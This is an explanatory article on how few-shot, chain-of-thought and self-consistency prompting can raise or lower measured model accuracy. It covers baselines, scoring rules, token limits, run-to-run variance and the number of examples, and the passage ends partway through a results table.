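# When More Elaborate Prompts Lower Performance: Few-Shot, Chain-of-Thought and Self-Consistency Prompting in Model Evaluation

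## Few-shot, chain-of-thought and self-consistency prompting explained

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues. Prompting steers the model through the text a user gives it to continue, called the prompt, without changing the model itself. The wording of the prompt can make a large difference. One 2022 model solved about one in eight of a set of school arithmetic problems with the plainest prompt and about three in four with the most elaborate.

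Three prompting methods became standard between 2020 and 2022. Few-shot prompting places some solved examples before the question. Chain-of-thought prompting uses instructions or examples to get the model to write out its reasoning before its final answer. Self-consistency samples several reasoned answers to one question and returns the most frequent final answer. People who test models use these methods, often together, to get the best performance. Later experiments found many cases where adding them hurts performance, though at first they seemed to do little harm. They can lower accuracy, and they can also change how many true cases a model finds and how often it declines to answer.

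### From a prompt to an answer

A language model estimates a probability distribution over text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt *x*, the model gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

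Each token therefore depends on all the text before it, including what the model has just written. Chain-of-thought prompting relies on this, because the reasoning a model writes first changes the probabilities of the possible answers.

A model commonly picks each token in one of two ways. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. Self-consistency needs sampling because voting among identical answers would be pointless.

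In the last step, a program extracts the answer, such as a number, a letter or a yes, from the model's text. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, took the first part of the output that fitted the required format, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. They also tried two cues for drawing out the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same model's zero-shot accuracy was 12.7% with one cue and 54.3% with the other. Guessing gets about half of such questions right, so the lower figure can hardly measure what the model knew. Most likely, many of its replies contained no usable yes or no.

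### One problem under five prompts

Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and the teachers hand out 95 pencils. The problem is to find how many remain, and the answer is 49.

Zero-shot prompting asks the question without showing any solved example:

> A school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each box. The teachers hand out 95 pencils. How many pencils remain? The answer is

The model has to give a direct answer, which means producing the number at once without written reasoning. It must do both the multiplication and the subtraction in the computation that produces the next token or two.

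Few-shot prompting with answers only puts solved problems in front. Each example is a "shot", so this prompt has two:

> A farmer has 5 crates with 8 melons in each and sells 13 melons. How many melons remain? The answer is 27.
>
> Mia's book has 90 pages. She reads 15 pages a day for 4 days. How many pages remain? The answer is 30.
>
> A school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each box. The teachers hand out 95 pencils. How many pencils remain? The answer is

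The examples make it clear that the answer is a bare number and suggest that the problems take more than one step, but they don't show how to get from 5, 8 and 13 to 27. Such information can still help a lot, because instructions alone are often vague. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a request for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash, which leaves it unclear what the table should contain or how it should look.

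In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) repeatedly deleted pieces of a few-shot prompt, keeping a deletion only if the model's output still matched the original. Across six models, they could remove 65.3% of the characters on average. The remaining text was mostly format elements (labels, declarations, logical expressions) rather than ordinary prose. The models had to turn programming requests into logical formulas in a rigid layout. This task depends heavily on format, so the share of removable text would probably be different for arithmetic.

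Zero-shot chain-of-thought goes back to the bare question and changes the ending:

> A school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each box. The teachers hand out 95 pencils. How many pencils remain? Let's think step by step.

A model might continue, "Six boxes of 24 pencils make 144 pencils. 144 − 95 = 49." Kojima and colleagues then ran the model again on the question, the reasoning and a closing cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The sentence they added to the first prompt was the same for every task. It contains no information about pencils or arithmetic, but it directs the model to work through the problem before answering.

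Few-shot chain-of-thought adds information and a procedure at once, by writing the working into the examples:

> A farmer has 5 crates with 8 melons in each and sells 13 melons. How many melons remain? 5 crates of 8 melons make 40 melons. 40 − 13 = 27. The answer is 27.
>
> Mia's book has 90 pages. She reads 15 pages a day for 4 days. How many pages remain? 4 days of 15 pages make 60 pages. 90 − 60 = 30. The answer is 30.
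>
> A school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each box. The teachers hand out 95 pencils. How many pencils remain?

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. On the problems they used to test why it works, the benefit came from written steps that the model could use before it answered. To check whether the extra computing time of a longer reply explained the benefit, they had models replace the reasoning with a row of dots, as many as the needed equation had characters. Accuracy was about the same as with answer-only examples. To check whether the worked examples merely helped the model draw on relevant knowledge, they moved the reasoning to after the answer, and accuracy was again about the same as with no reasoning.

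Self-consistency with five samples leaves the text of the last prompt exactly as it is. The evaluator samples five replies. Suppose they end in 49, 59, 49, 144 and 49: one has slipped in the subtraction and one has forgotten to subtract. The most frequent answer is 49, and that is the one returned. In symbols, with *m* samples and final answers a₁ to aₘ, the method returns the answer *a* with the largest count:

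argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample *i* gave the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The reasoning itself has no vote. What self-consistency adds is a rule for combining answers, and it sits outside the model, which has no access to the other samples. The rule needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice letters much better than essays. It also costs five times as much to run.

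The three methods can fail separately. The examples in a few-shot prompt may mislead the model, the step-by-step work in chain-of-thought prompting may be a bad way to do the task, and the vote in self-consistency will select a wrong answer if the model gives it most often.

### The original claims

Few-shot prompting became widely known with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that OpenAI described in 2020. Until then, getting a model to do a new task well usually meant fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues showed that a few dozen examples in the prompt could sometimes be enough. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a larger set.

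Wei and colleagues at Google added written reasoning to the eight examples in a few-shot prompt. On their main test, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems called GSM8K, this raised the score of Google's largest model, PaLM 540B, from 17.9% with answer-only examples to 56.9%. Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples and added only "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on the same benchmark from 10.4% to 40.7%. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They took 40 samples per question and raised PaLM's score from 56.5% (their own measurement of few-shot chain-of-thought) to 74.4%.

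Kojima and colleagues put figures for all five prompts on PaLM 540B side by side, taking the few-shot ones from the two Google papers:

| Prompt | What it adds to the bare question | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | nothing | 12.5% |
| Few-shot, answers only | information | 17.9% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | a procedure | 43.0% |
| Few-shot chain-of-thought | information and a procedure | 56.9% |
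| Self-consistency over few-shot chain-of-thought | information, a procedure and a combination rule | 74.4% |

On GSM8K, information alone raised the score by 5.4 points, and a procedure alone raised it by 30.5. Text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% with either two or eight answer-only examples. The models apparently lacked room to work through the problems more than they lacked an idea of what a word problem looks like. That order could easily be reversed on another kind of task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which surveyed the literature and tested 14 models, found large benefits from chain-of-thought mainly in mathematics and logic.

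Every addition in the table raised the score, which largely explains why people came to treat added structure as safe. Brown and colleagues had reported that performance improved with a task description and with more examples, and that this held for most of their tasks. Wang and colleagues found that 40 samples did consistently better than fewer. It seemed that a longer prompt would at worst waste some computing.

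The same papers reported exceptions. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and scored lower than with answer-only examples, and that chain-of-thought prompting barely helped or lowered scores on one-step problems. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, "Let's think step by step" lowered text-davinci-002's score from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. These exceptions seemed easy to discount. Large models would replace small ones, and when Kojima and colleagues read the CommonsenseQA replies, they found much of the reasoning sound and suggested that the score did not capture an improvement.

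Self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chain-of-thought answers, seemed to fix the remaining cases where chain-of-thought lowered accuracy. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with answer-only examples, 79.1% with chain-of-thought and 86.3% with self-consistency. Wang and colleagues concluded that voting made it reliable to add reasoning to such tasks. However, their comparison used no vote for the answer-only condition, so it doesn't show how well that condition would have done with one.

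### Measures and terms

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, can be misleading when the cases of interest are rare. Suppose a model checks 100 contracts, 20 of which contain an unlawful clause, and flags 25, 15 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of true cases that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its accuracy is 85%, because it also correctly left 70 contracts unflagged. A model that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 80% and a recall of zero.

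Abstention means declining to answer, as when a model replies "I don't know" to a question about a village's first mayor. An effect is non-monotonic if it changes direction as more of something is added. For example, accuracy might rise from 60% to 70% with four examples and then fall to 55% with thirty-two.

Elicitation is the evaluator's choice of prompts, tools, sampling and training to bring out what a model can do, such as allowing it to use a calculator. Capability is what the model can do under suitable conditions, not its score on one test. All the rows in the table above are for the same PaLM model, so its 12.5% score with the zero-shot prompt was a poor guide to its capability in arithmetic.

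### Reasoning models

The founding papers studied models that wrote out their reasoning because a prompt led them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce extended reasoning before answering without a request from the user. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, these models generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of internal reasoning tokens before they reply. The same page advises developers to state the goal, the constraints and the form of the output without prescribing every intermediate step, which is close to the opposite of a prompt full of worked examples.

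Users can no longer turn off reasoning in several current flagship models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as lacking the "none" setting for reasoning, though the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to disable reasoning, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 allows it at most of its effort settings. Google Cloud says reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

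A zero-shot prompt to a reasoning model may already trigger a long chain of thought that the evaluator can't see. OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, so evaluators who try self-consistency on GPT-6 Astra lose the usual control over how much the samples differ. Switching to a model with reasoning turned off does not fully restore direct answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that many models write out their working even when the user asks for the answer alone.

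## What it means for a prompt to help or hurt

A prompting method helps if the model scores higher with it than without it. The usual measure is the gain:

gain = accuracy with the method − accuracy in the baseline

A method's gain is its accuracy minus the baseline accuracy, in percentage points, for the same model and questions. If a model gets 70% of the questions right with chain-of-thought and 62% in the baseline, the gain is 8 points. A negative gain means that the method hurt.

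A prompt's measured effect depends on how the model responds to the baseline prompt, which replies the scoring rule counts as correct, and how the evaluator words both prompts. Changing any of these can turn a gain into a loss, even when the model stays the same.

### Two baselines for chain-of-thought

The baseline for chain-of-thought prompting is a direct answer, without written reasoning. In what Ariel and colleagues call the requested baseline, the evaluator asks for the answer alone but doesn't restrict the model's output, so the model can ignore the request and reason in writing anyway. In what they call the forced baseline, the evaluator begins the answer on the model's behalf and allows it only a handful of further tokens, too few for any written reasoning.

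They compared the two on 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH-500, and the logic and language tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. They had each model answer with chain-of-thought, then asked for only the final answer, then forced an answer of at most 16 tokens. They repeated everything under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the gains, so that one lucky wording wouldn't decide the result. They ran the same experiment on six larger models, the largest with 675 billion parameters. They also ran it on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with fewer questions and its reasoning mode off.

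Many models did not follow the request. Ariel and colleagues use *w* for the share of a model's requested answers that run past 16 tokens. It averaged 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, and on GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models. In a sample of answers, a judge model found a step towards the answer in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, and in almost none of the short ones. So *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour in other models. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out reasoning in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions.

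When a model reasons in its baseline answers, its baseline score rises and chain-of-thought has less to add. Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the requests on 398 MATH-500 questions. The same chain-of-thought answers scored 2.7 points above the requested baseline and 16.0 points above the forced one. The 2.7-point gain alone understates how much the model benefits from written reasoning, because most of its answers in the requested baseline already contained some.

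Because *w* varies so much between models, the baseline also changes which models seem to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues checked which model in every pair gained more under each baseline. The order changed for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Differences between templates explain only a small part of this, since two random templates under the same baseline gave the same order for 92% to 96% of pairs. Some reversals involved models with nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than 5 points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those also changed order.

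In 16 of the 20 published comparisons that the researchers examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in the baseline. The researchers also used eight series of models, each in several sizes, to test the common claim that larger models gain more from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, the claim held for seven series under the requested baseline and four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held for six under the requested baseline and all eight under the forced one.

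### Correcting for reasoning in the baseline

An evaluator who knows *w* can estimate one gain from the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its forced accuracy and R its requested accuracy. Suppose that long requested answers are right as often as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as often as forced answers. Then

R = (1 − w)F + wC

and subtracting both sides from C gives

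C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

The model keeps only the share 1 − w of its forced-baseline gain. Here are two invented models:

| | F | C | w | Gain over forced baseline | Estimated gain over requested baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 80% | 0.80 | 50 points | 0.20 × 50 = 10 points |
| Model B | 50% | 75% | 0.08 | 25 points | 0.92 × 25 = 23 points |

Chain-of-thought helps model A twice as much as model B over the forced baseline, but model B gains more than twice as much as model A over the requested baseline. Model A writes long answers to 80% of the requests, so its accuracy on the requested baseline is already 70%, compared with 52% for model B.

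For Qwen4-Max, the formula predicts a gain of 3.4 points over the requested baseline, and the measured gain was 2.7. The formula also recovers much of the 29 models' ranking by requested-baseline gain. On MATH-500, the uncorrected forced-baseline gains ordered 84 of the 406 model pairs differently from the requested-baseline gains, and the correction reduced this to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number of such pairs from 83 to 48.

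The assumptions behind the formula are only roughly true. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, so the questions they answered briefly aren't a fair sample of the whole set.

The correction failed on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Ariel and colleagues held the benchmark back until they had finished their other analyses. Chain-of-thought made little difference, with a mean gain of 0.9 points over the requested baseline and −1.3 over the forced one, so whether it helped or hurt depended on the baseline. The answers are often long names, and a reply can therefore run past 16 tokens without any reasoning. Only 20% of the long answers contained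 a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't solve the problem, because most of the replies that did contain reasoning were shorter than that.

### Five examples that help in one baseline and hurt in the other

The same problem affects few-shot prompting. Ariel and colleagues placed five example questions, with only their answers, before each GSM8K question. When they let the models write freely both with and without the examples, the examples lowered mean accuracy by 5.67 points. When they forced the answer in both cases, the examples raised accuracy by 2.87 points.

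The likely reason is that the examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning, cutting *w* from 43.7% to 4.0%. A model that has just seen five bare answers tends to write a bare answer too, without the working that had been helping it. Under the forced baseline, the models were already answering without working, so only the benefit of the extra information remained. The loss of 5.67 points matters to anyone who would use these prompts as they stand, but it isn't evidence that the examples confused the models about arithmetic.

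Wei and colleagues also used answer-only examples as their baseline for chain-of-thought, and these probably discouraged written working in the same way. If so, this problem is less likely to affect the 39-point gain they reported for PaLM on GSM8K than a gain over a bare request.

### Choosing a baseline

A team that will send its models a plain request for the answer should measure gains over that request, because any unprompted reasoning will also occur in use. Ariel and colleagues estimated the loss from using the wrong baseline. In their example, a team had the budget to run only one in three of its models with chain-of-thought, and it picked the ones with the largest gains. If the team ranked them by gains over the forced baseline but then used plain requests, it gave up an extra 8.80 points per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.08 on MATH-500. With the opposite mistake, it gave up 2.42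 to 3.00 points on the three main benchmarks.

The forced baseline is better suited to measuring how much written reasoning contributes, but starting a model's reply can disturb its behavior in other ways. One model in the panel, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave long answers to only 4% of MATH-500 requests, yet it scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it.

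Lei and colleagues found that beginning the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box lowered the accuracy of four models on yes-or-no questions by about 9 points. Lost reasoning can hardly explain that drop, because models with thinking off had written visible reasoning in only about 5% of such answers, and a strict instruction to answer without reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged. On open-ended mathematics, the strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points across five models, while the prefilled answer lowered it by 51 points across four. Part of the larger drop occurred because only the first box was scored, and some models gave a different answer after it.

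The requested baseline has a weakness too, because it depends on how the request is worded. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings of the sentence asking for the final answer. Switching between them changed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K, compared with 1% under the forced baseline. When they left out any instruction about working, *w* rose to 100%. When they forbade working "under any circumstances", the models still gave long answers a third of the time. Accuracy under the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% throughout.

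They advise reporting how the evaluator obtained the direct answer, along with each model's *w*. A team that doesn't yet know how it will use its models can split a trial between the two baselines. On GSM8K, this reduced the worse of the two possible losses from 2.78 to 1.83 points per chosen model.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

A scoring program can also make a prompt look harmful. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K replies with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that matched phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equation gave 54.59%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. This mistake should affect chain-of-thought prompts most, since a bare answer has no intermediate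 numbers to pick up.

Ariel and colleagues scored their replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, a box, and content scoring also accepts a correct answer in another form. When human raters checked replies that only content scoring had accepted, they judged 98.1% of them correct. The choice had large effects on the measured gain:

- On BIG-Bench Hard, the median model's chain-of-thought gain over the forced baseline was 11.2 points with strict scoring and 23.7 with content scoring. Chain-of-thought replies missed the required format more often than forced ones.
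- On GSM8K, one of the larger models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, usually answered requests with a bare number and no box. Strict scoring gave it a requested accuracy of 11.4% instead of 40.2%, which inflated its chain-of-thought gain from 56.8 to 85.4 points.
- On BIG-Bench Hard, five answer-only examples raised requested accuracy by 21.72 points with strict scoring but only 1.42 with content scoring. The examples had mostly taught the models where to put the answer.

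A scoring error of this kind can reverse a comparison between prompts. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that common GSM8K scoring programs take the last number in a reply as the answer. Models given no examples often put their answer in a box and may write more after it, which made zero-shot chain-of-thought look worse than few-shot chain-of-thought. When the researchers scored the boxed answer instead, zero-shot came out ahead. That comparison was slightly unfair to few-shot prompts because it corrected only the zero-shot scores. But when the researchers applied the corrected rule to every prompt, recent models still mostly did no better with eight examples than with none.

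*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes a contest on linguistics problems in which 33 teams tried chain-of-thought prompting. It hurt performance on average, and none of the top six teams kept it. The reasons given are that reasoning text made answers harder to extract and used up running time. Format errors were also common in the raw answers of leading models, and better extraction raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1. The contest doesn't show how much chain-of-thought would still have hurt performance if extraction had been perfect.

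Scoring can also exaggerate how much the wording of a prompt matters. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on the science questions of ARC-Challenge by the probability it gave each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. Verma found a similar failure on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One model scored between 75% and 77% under three suitable scoring methods. It scored 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when the program looked for the answer letter's probability at a position where the prompt format didn't reliably put the letter.

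On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues got results as stable as a judge model's by using a rule that recognises equivalent expressions. Strict scoring is still the right test when another program has to read the answer, because a correct number in the wrong place is useless to that program.

### Replies that stop too early

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may write, which lowers the scores of prompts that produce long replies. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with its thinking mode off and changed only the limit. The model's score rose from 0.08% at 8 tokens to 51.55% at 256 and 93.18% at 1,024. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of the replies were cut off. In a separate run at 256 tokens with thinking on, the model scored 8.4% because it ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. An evaluator who overlooked the limit could wrongly conclude from the two 256-token runs that thinking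 lowers accuracy by 43 points.

The problem can persist at much higher limits. Ariel and colleagues switched on the built-in reasoning mode of eight models and allowed 30,720 tokens per reply. On MATH-500, the models averaged 85.5% in this mode and 90.2% with chain-of-thought prompting, so reasoning mode seemed to hurt. The shortfall came from the models that often hit the limit. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 34% of its replies cut off and scored 65.9% in reasoning mode, against 92.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. Qwen3-14B rarely hit the limit and scored 97.5% in reasoning mode, against 87.8% with chain-of-thought prompting. Under the 3,072-token limit used for chain-of-thought prompting, the average in reasoning mode dropped to 51.7%.

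Whether a cut-off reply counts as false harm depends on the limit. An evaluator who sets the limit at 256 tokens makes the task impossible for a thinking model. A model that hasn't finished a school-level problem after 30,000 tokens has a real fault from the user's point of view, though that fault is a failure to stop and may have little to do with its mathematical ability.

### Different wordings and repeated runs

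Even with a good scoring rule and enough room, one pair of scores is weak evidence, because a different wording might have given a different gain. Verma put the same five examples before 1,000 MMLU questions in five different orders, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The original order gave the lowest score, so anyone who had tried only that order could easily have concluded that examples hurt this model.

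The effect isn't always so large. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared three prompts on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and found no significant difference between them for any of the eight models. The strongest model scored about 98% with every prompt, so a better prompt could have raised its score by only about two percentage points.

Scores also change when an evaluator repeats exactly the same test. *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, measured this by running every model and condition three times. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the smallest difference that two single runs can reliably show is about

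1.96 × σ × √2

The formula includes √2 because both runs vary. Pooled over all conditions, σ was 0.70 points, so a difference of less than about 1.9 points could easily be chance. Across models and conditions, σ ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. In that Kimi K3 condition, the same formula gives a threshold of nearly 7 points, although three runs give only a rough estimate of σ for any single condition.

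Repeating a test on the same questions doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides it into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Data variance comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have been easier. Running the model more times on the same questions reduces only the prediction variance.

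Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. If two models each solve about half of the problems, their overall scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Evaluators can always compare two prompts on one model problem by problem, because they use the same questions for both. Many reported gains and losses from prompts are smaller than 8 points, so a single run per prompt can't establish them on a test of this size.

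### Average accuracy and individual questions

An average can hide harm. If a prompt makes *g* wrong answers right and *l* right answers wrong out of *N* questions, then

gain = (g − l) / N

and the standard error of the gain is roughly √(g + l) / N. Two examples from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* have nearly the same average gain but very different counts. Turning on GPT-5's thinking gained 38 questions and lost 3, a gain of 3.4 points. Using self-consistency with five samples on a small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, gained 98 questions and lost 58, a gain of 3.9 points. The standard errors are about 0.6 and 1.2 points, so both methods probably helped on average. In the second case, though, more than a third of the changed answers changed for the worse.

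Some of those 58 losses must be due to chance. The small model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of the questions, so a correct first answer was often luck. An evaluator has to ask each question many times under each prompt to distinguish losses caused by the prompt from those caused by chance.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" on 198 PhD-level science questions, with 100 attempts per question. For GPT-4o, the choice of phrase made no significant difference overall, but it changed accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. These are the most extreme of the 198 questions, but gaps that large over 100 attempts are very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers found no explanation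 for why one phrase worked better than the other on a given question.

They also found that whether a prompt change hurts can depend on how reliable the answers have to be. Removing an instruction about answer format lowered the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts by 8.6 points, but hardly changed the share it got right on most attempts. This loss of consistency matters more to someone who asks once than to someone who asks many times and takes the majority answer.

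In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions themselves without changing their meaning or correct answers. They tested eight models and counted a question as harmed if the model got the original right and at least one rewording wrong. GPT-OSS-20B got 94.8% of the original GSM8K questions right, but it got every version right for only 38.0%. It got at least one version right for 99.0%.

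The 38.0% partly reflects how many chances the model had to fail. Each question had about 20 rewordings on average. A model that failed any given wording 5% of the time, independently of the others, would get the original and all 20 rewordings right for only about a third of the questions. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lost more questions than they gained from rewording, while the weakest often gained more than they lost. This is largely because a model that starts at 95% has few wrong answers left to correct.

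Their results are compatible with the small differences between templates that Hua and colleagues measured, because average accuracy can stay nearly constant while the model gets different questions right. Human raters in that study checked answers under all 12 templates and reached the same verdict every time for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest set.

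## When more worked examples lower accuracy

Worked examples can show a model how to write the answer, which labels are available, how common each label is, and how to get from the question to the answer. They can also mislead it about any of these. Suppose a prompt for sorting customer emails into complaints, orders and questions contains three examples, all of them complaints about refunds. The examples show that the answer is a single word, but they leave out two of the labels, suggest that most emails are complaints, and may lead the model to label any email about a refund as a complaint. A fourth example of the same kind would add no information and strengthen the wrong impression.

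### Order, frequent labels and wrong labels

Researchers noticed soon after GPT-3 appeared that few-shot scores were unstable. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced part of this instability to the model's biases towards labels that were frequent among the examples and labels that appeared near the end of the prompt. They measured these biases by replacing the question with a placeholder such as "N/A", which gives no reason to prefer any label, and then adjusted the model's probabilities to correct for them.

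Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) found that reordering the same examples could take a model from nearly the best known results to random guessing. Dwivedi and Soni, in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), put the effect at up to 30% in some models. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues note in *The Few-shot Dilemma* (2025) that more examples raised the average but did not much reduce this variation. Newer models still seem to have the problem, since Qwen3-8B's score changed considerably when Verma reordered its examples.

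Wrong labels often lower accuracy only slightly. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave the examples random labels, and accuracy on several classification tasks barely fell. They concluded that examples mostly convey the format and the kind of text to expect. But random labels contradict each other, so a model can hardly learn a wrong rule from them. Consistently wrong labels are more likely to mislead a model. Tang and colleagues cite later work in which large models followed labels that contradicted what they had learned in training, while small models could not. A stronger model may therefore be easier to mislead with bad examples.

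### Scores at each number of examples

Dwivedi and Soni asked five models to sort 200 news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision P and recall R for one label:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They averaged this over the four labels. On a scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
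| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first scoring program | 79.6 | 54.2 | 36.6 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 51.3 |

Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini gained a few points, too few to be statistically significant with 200 articles. Llama 3.1 8B needed one example to do the task properly, but with eight it fell almost back to its zero-shot score. Llama 4 Scout did best with no examples. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest zero-shot score of the five, lost 27 points with two examples, and then regained about half of the loss as more were added, forming a U-shaped curve. The drop is much too large to be due to chance in the selection of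 articles, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.4 to 94.5 with no examples and from 57.4 to 69.4 with two.

The shape of the curve also depends on the program that extracted the answers. With five examples in the prompt, the first program found no label in 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies. A second program reduced this to 2% and tripled the score. It also moved the lowest point of the curve from five examples to two.

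Dwivedi and Soni explain that the model had started to answer in full sentences, and they quote a reply ending in "I would classify this as: World". That can't be the whole explanation, because the first program, as printed, searches the entire reply for a label and would have found this one. They also stopped every reply after 20 tokens, and the quoted reply is longer than that. So it is unclear why the first program failed so often. The second program can also err, because it accepts the first label word it finds, even "world" in the middle of a sentence. The model probably did get worse with examples, but I wouldn't rely on the exact shape of the U.

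Another possible explanation is that prompts with fewer than four examples could not show all four labels, although the instruction listed them. This would fit Llama 3.3 70B's partial recovery at five examples, but not the results for Llama 4 Scout, which did as badly with eight examples as with one.

Other tasks produce other curves. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, gave models 1,500 multiple-choice questions about microscope images and other measurements of materials. They drew new examples at random for each question. These are the accuracies of five of the 15 models:

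| Model | 0 examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 64.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 66.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.7% | 53.9% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4% | 53.8% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49.9% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 44.1% | 45.1% |

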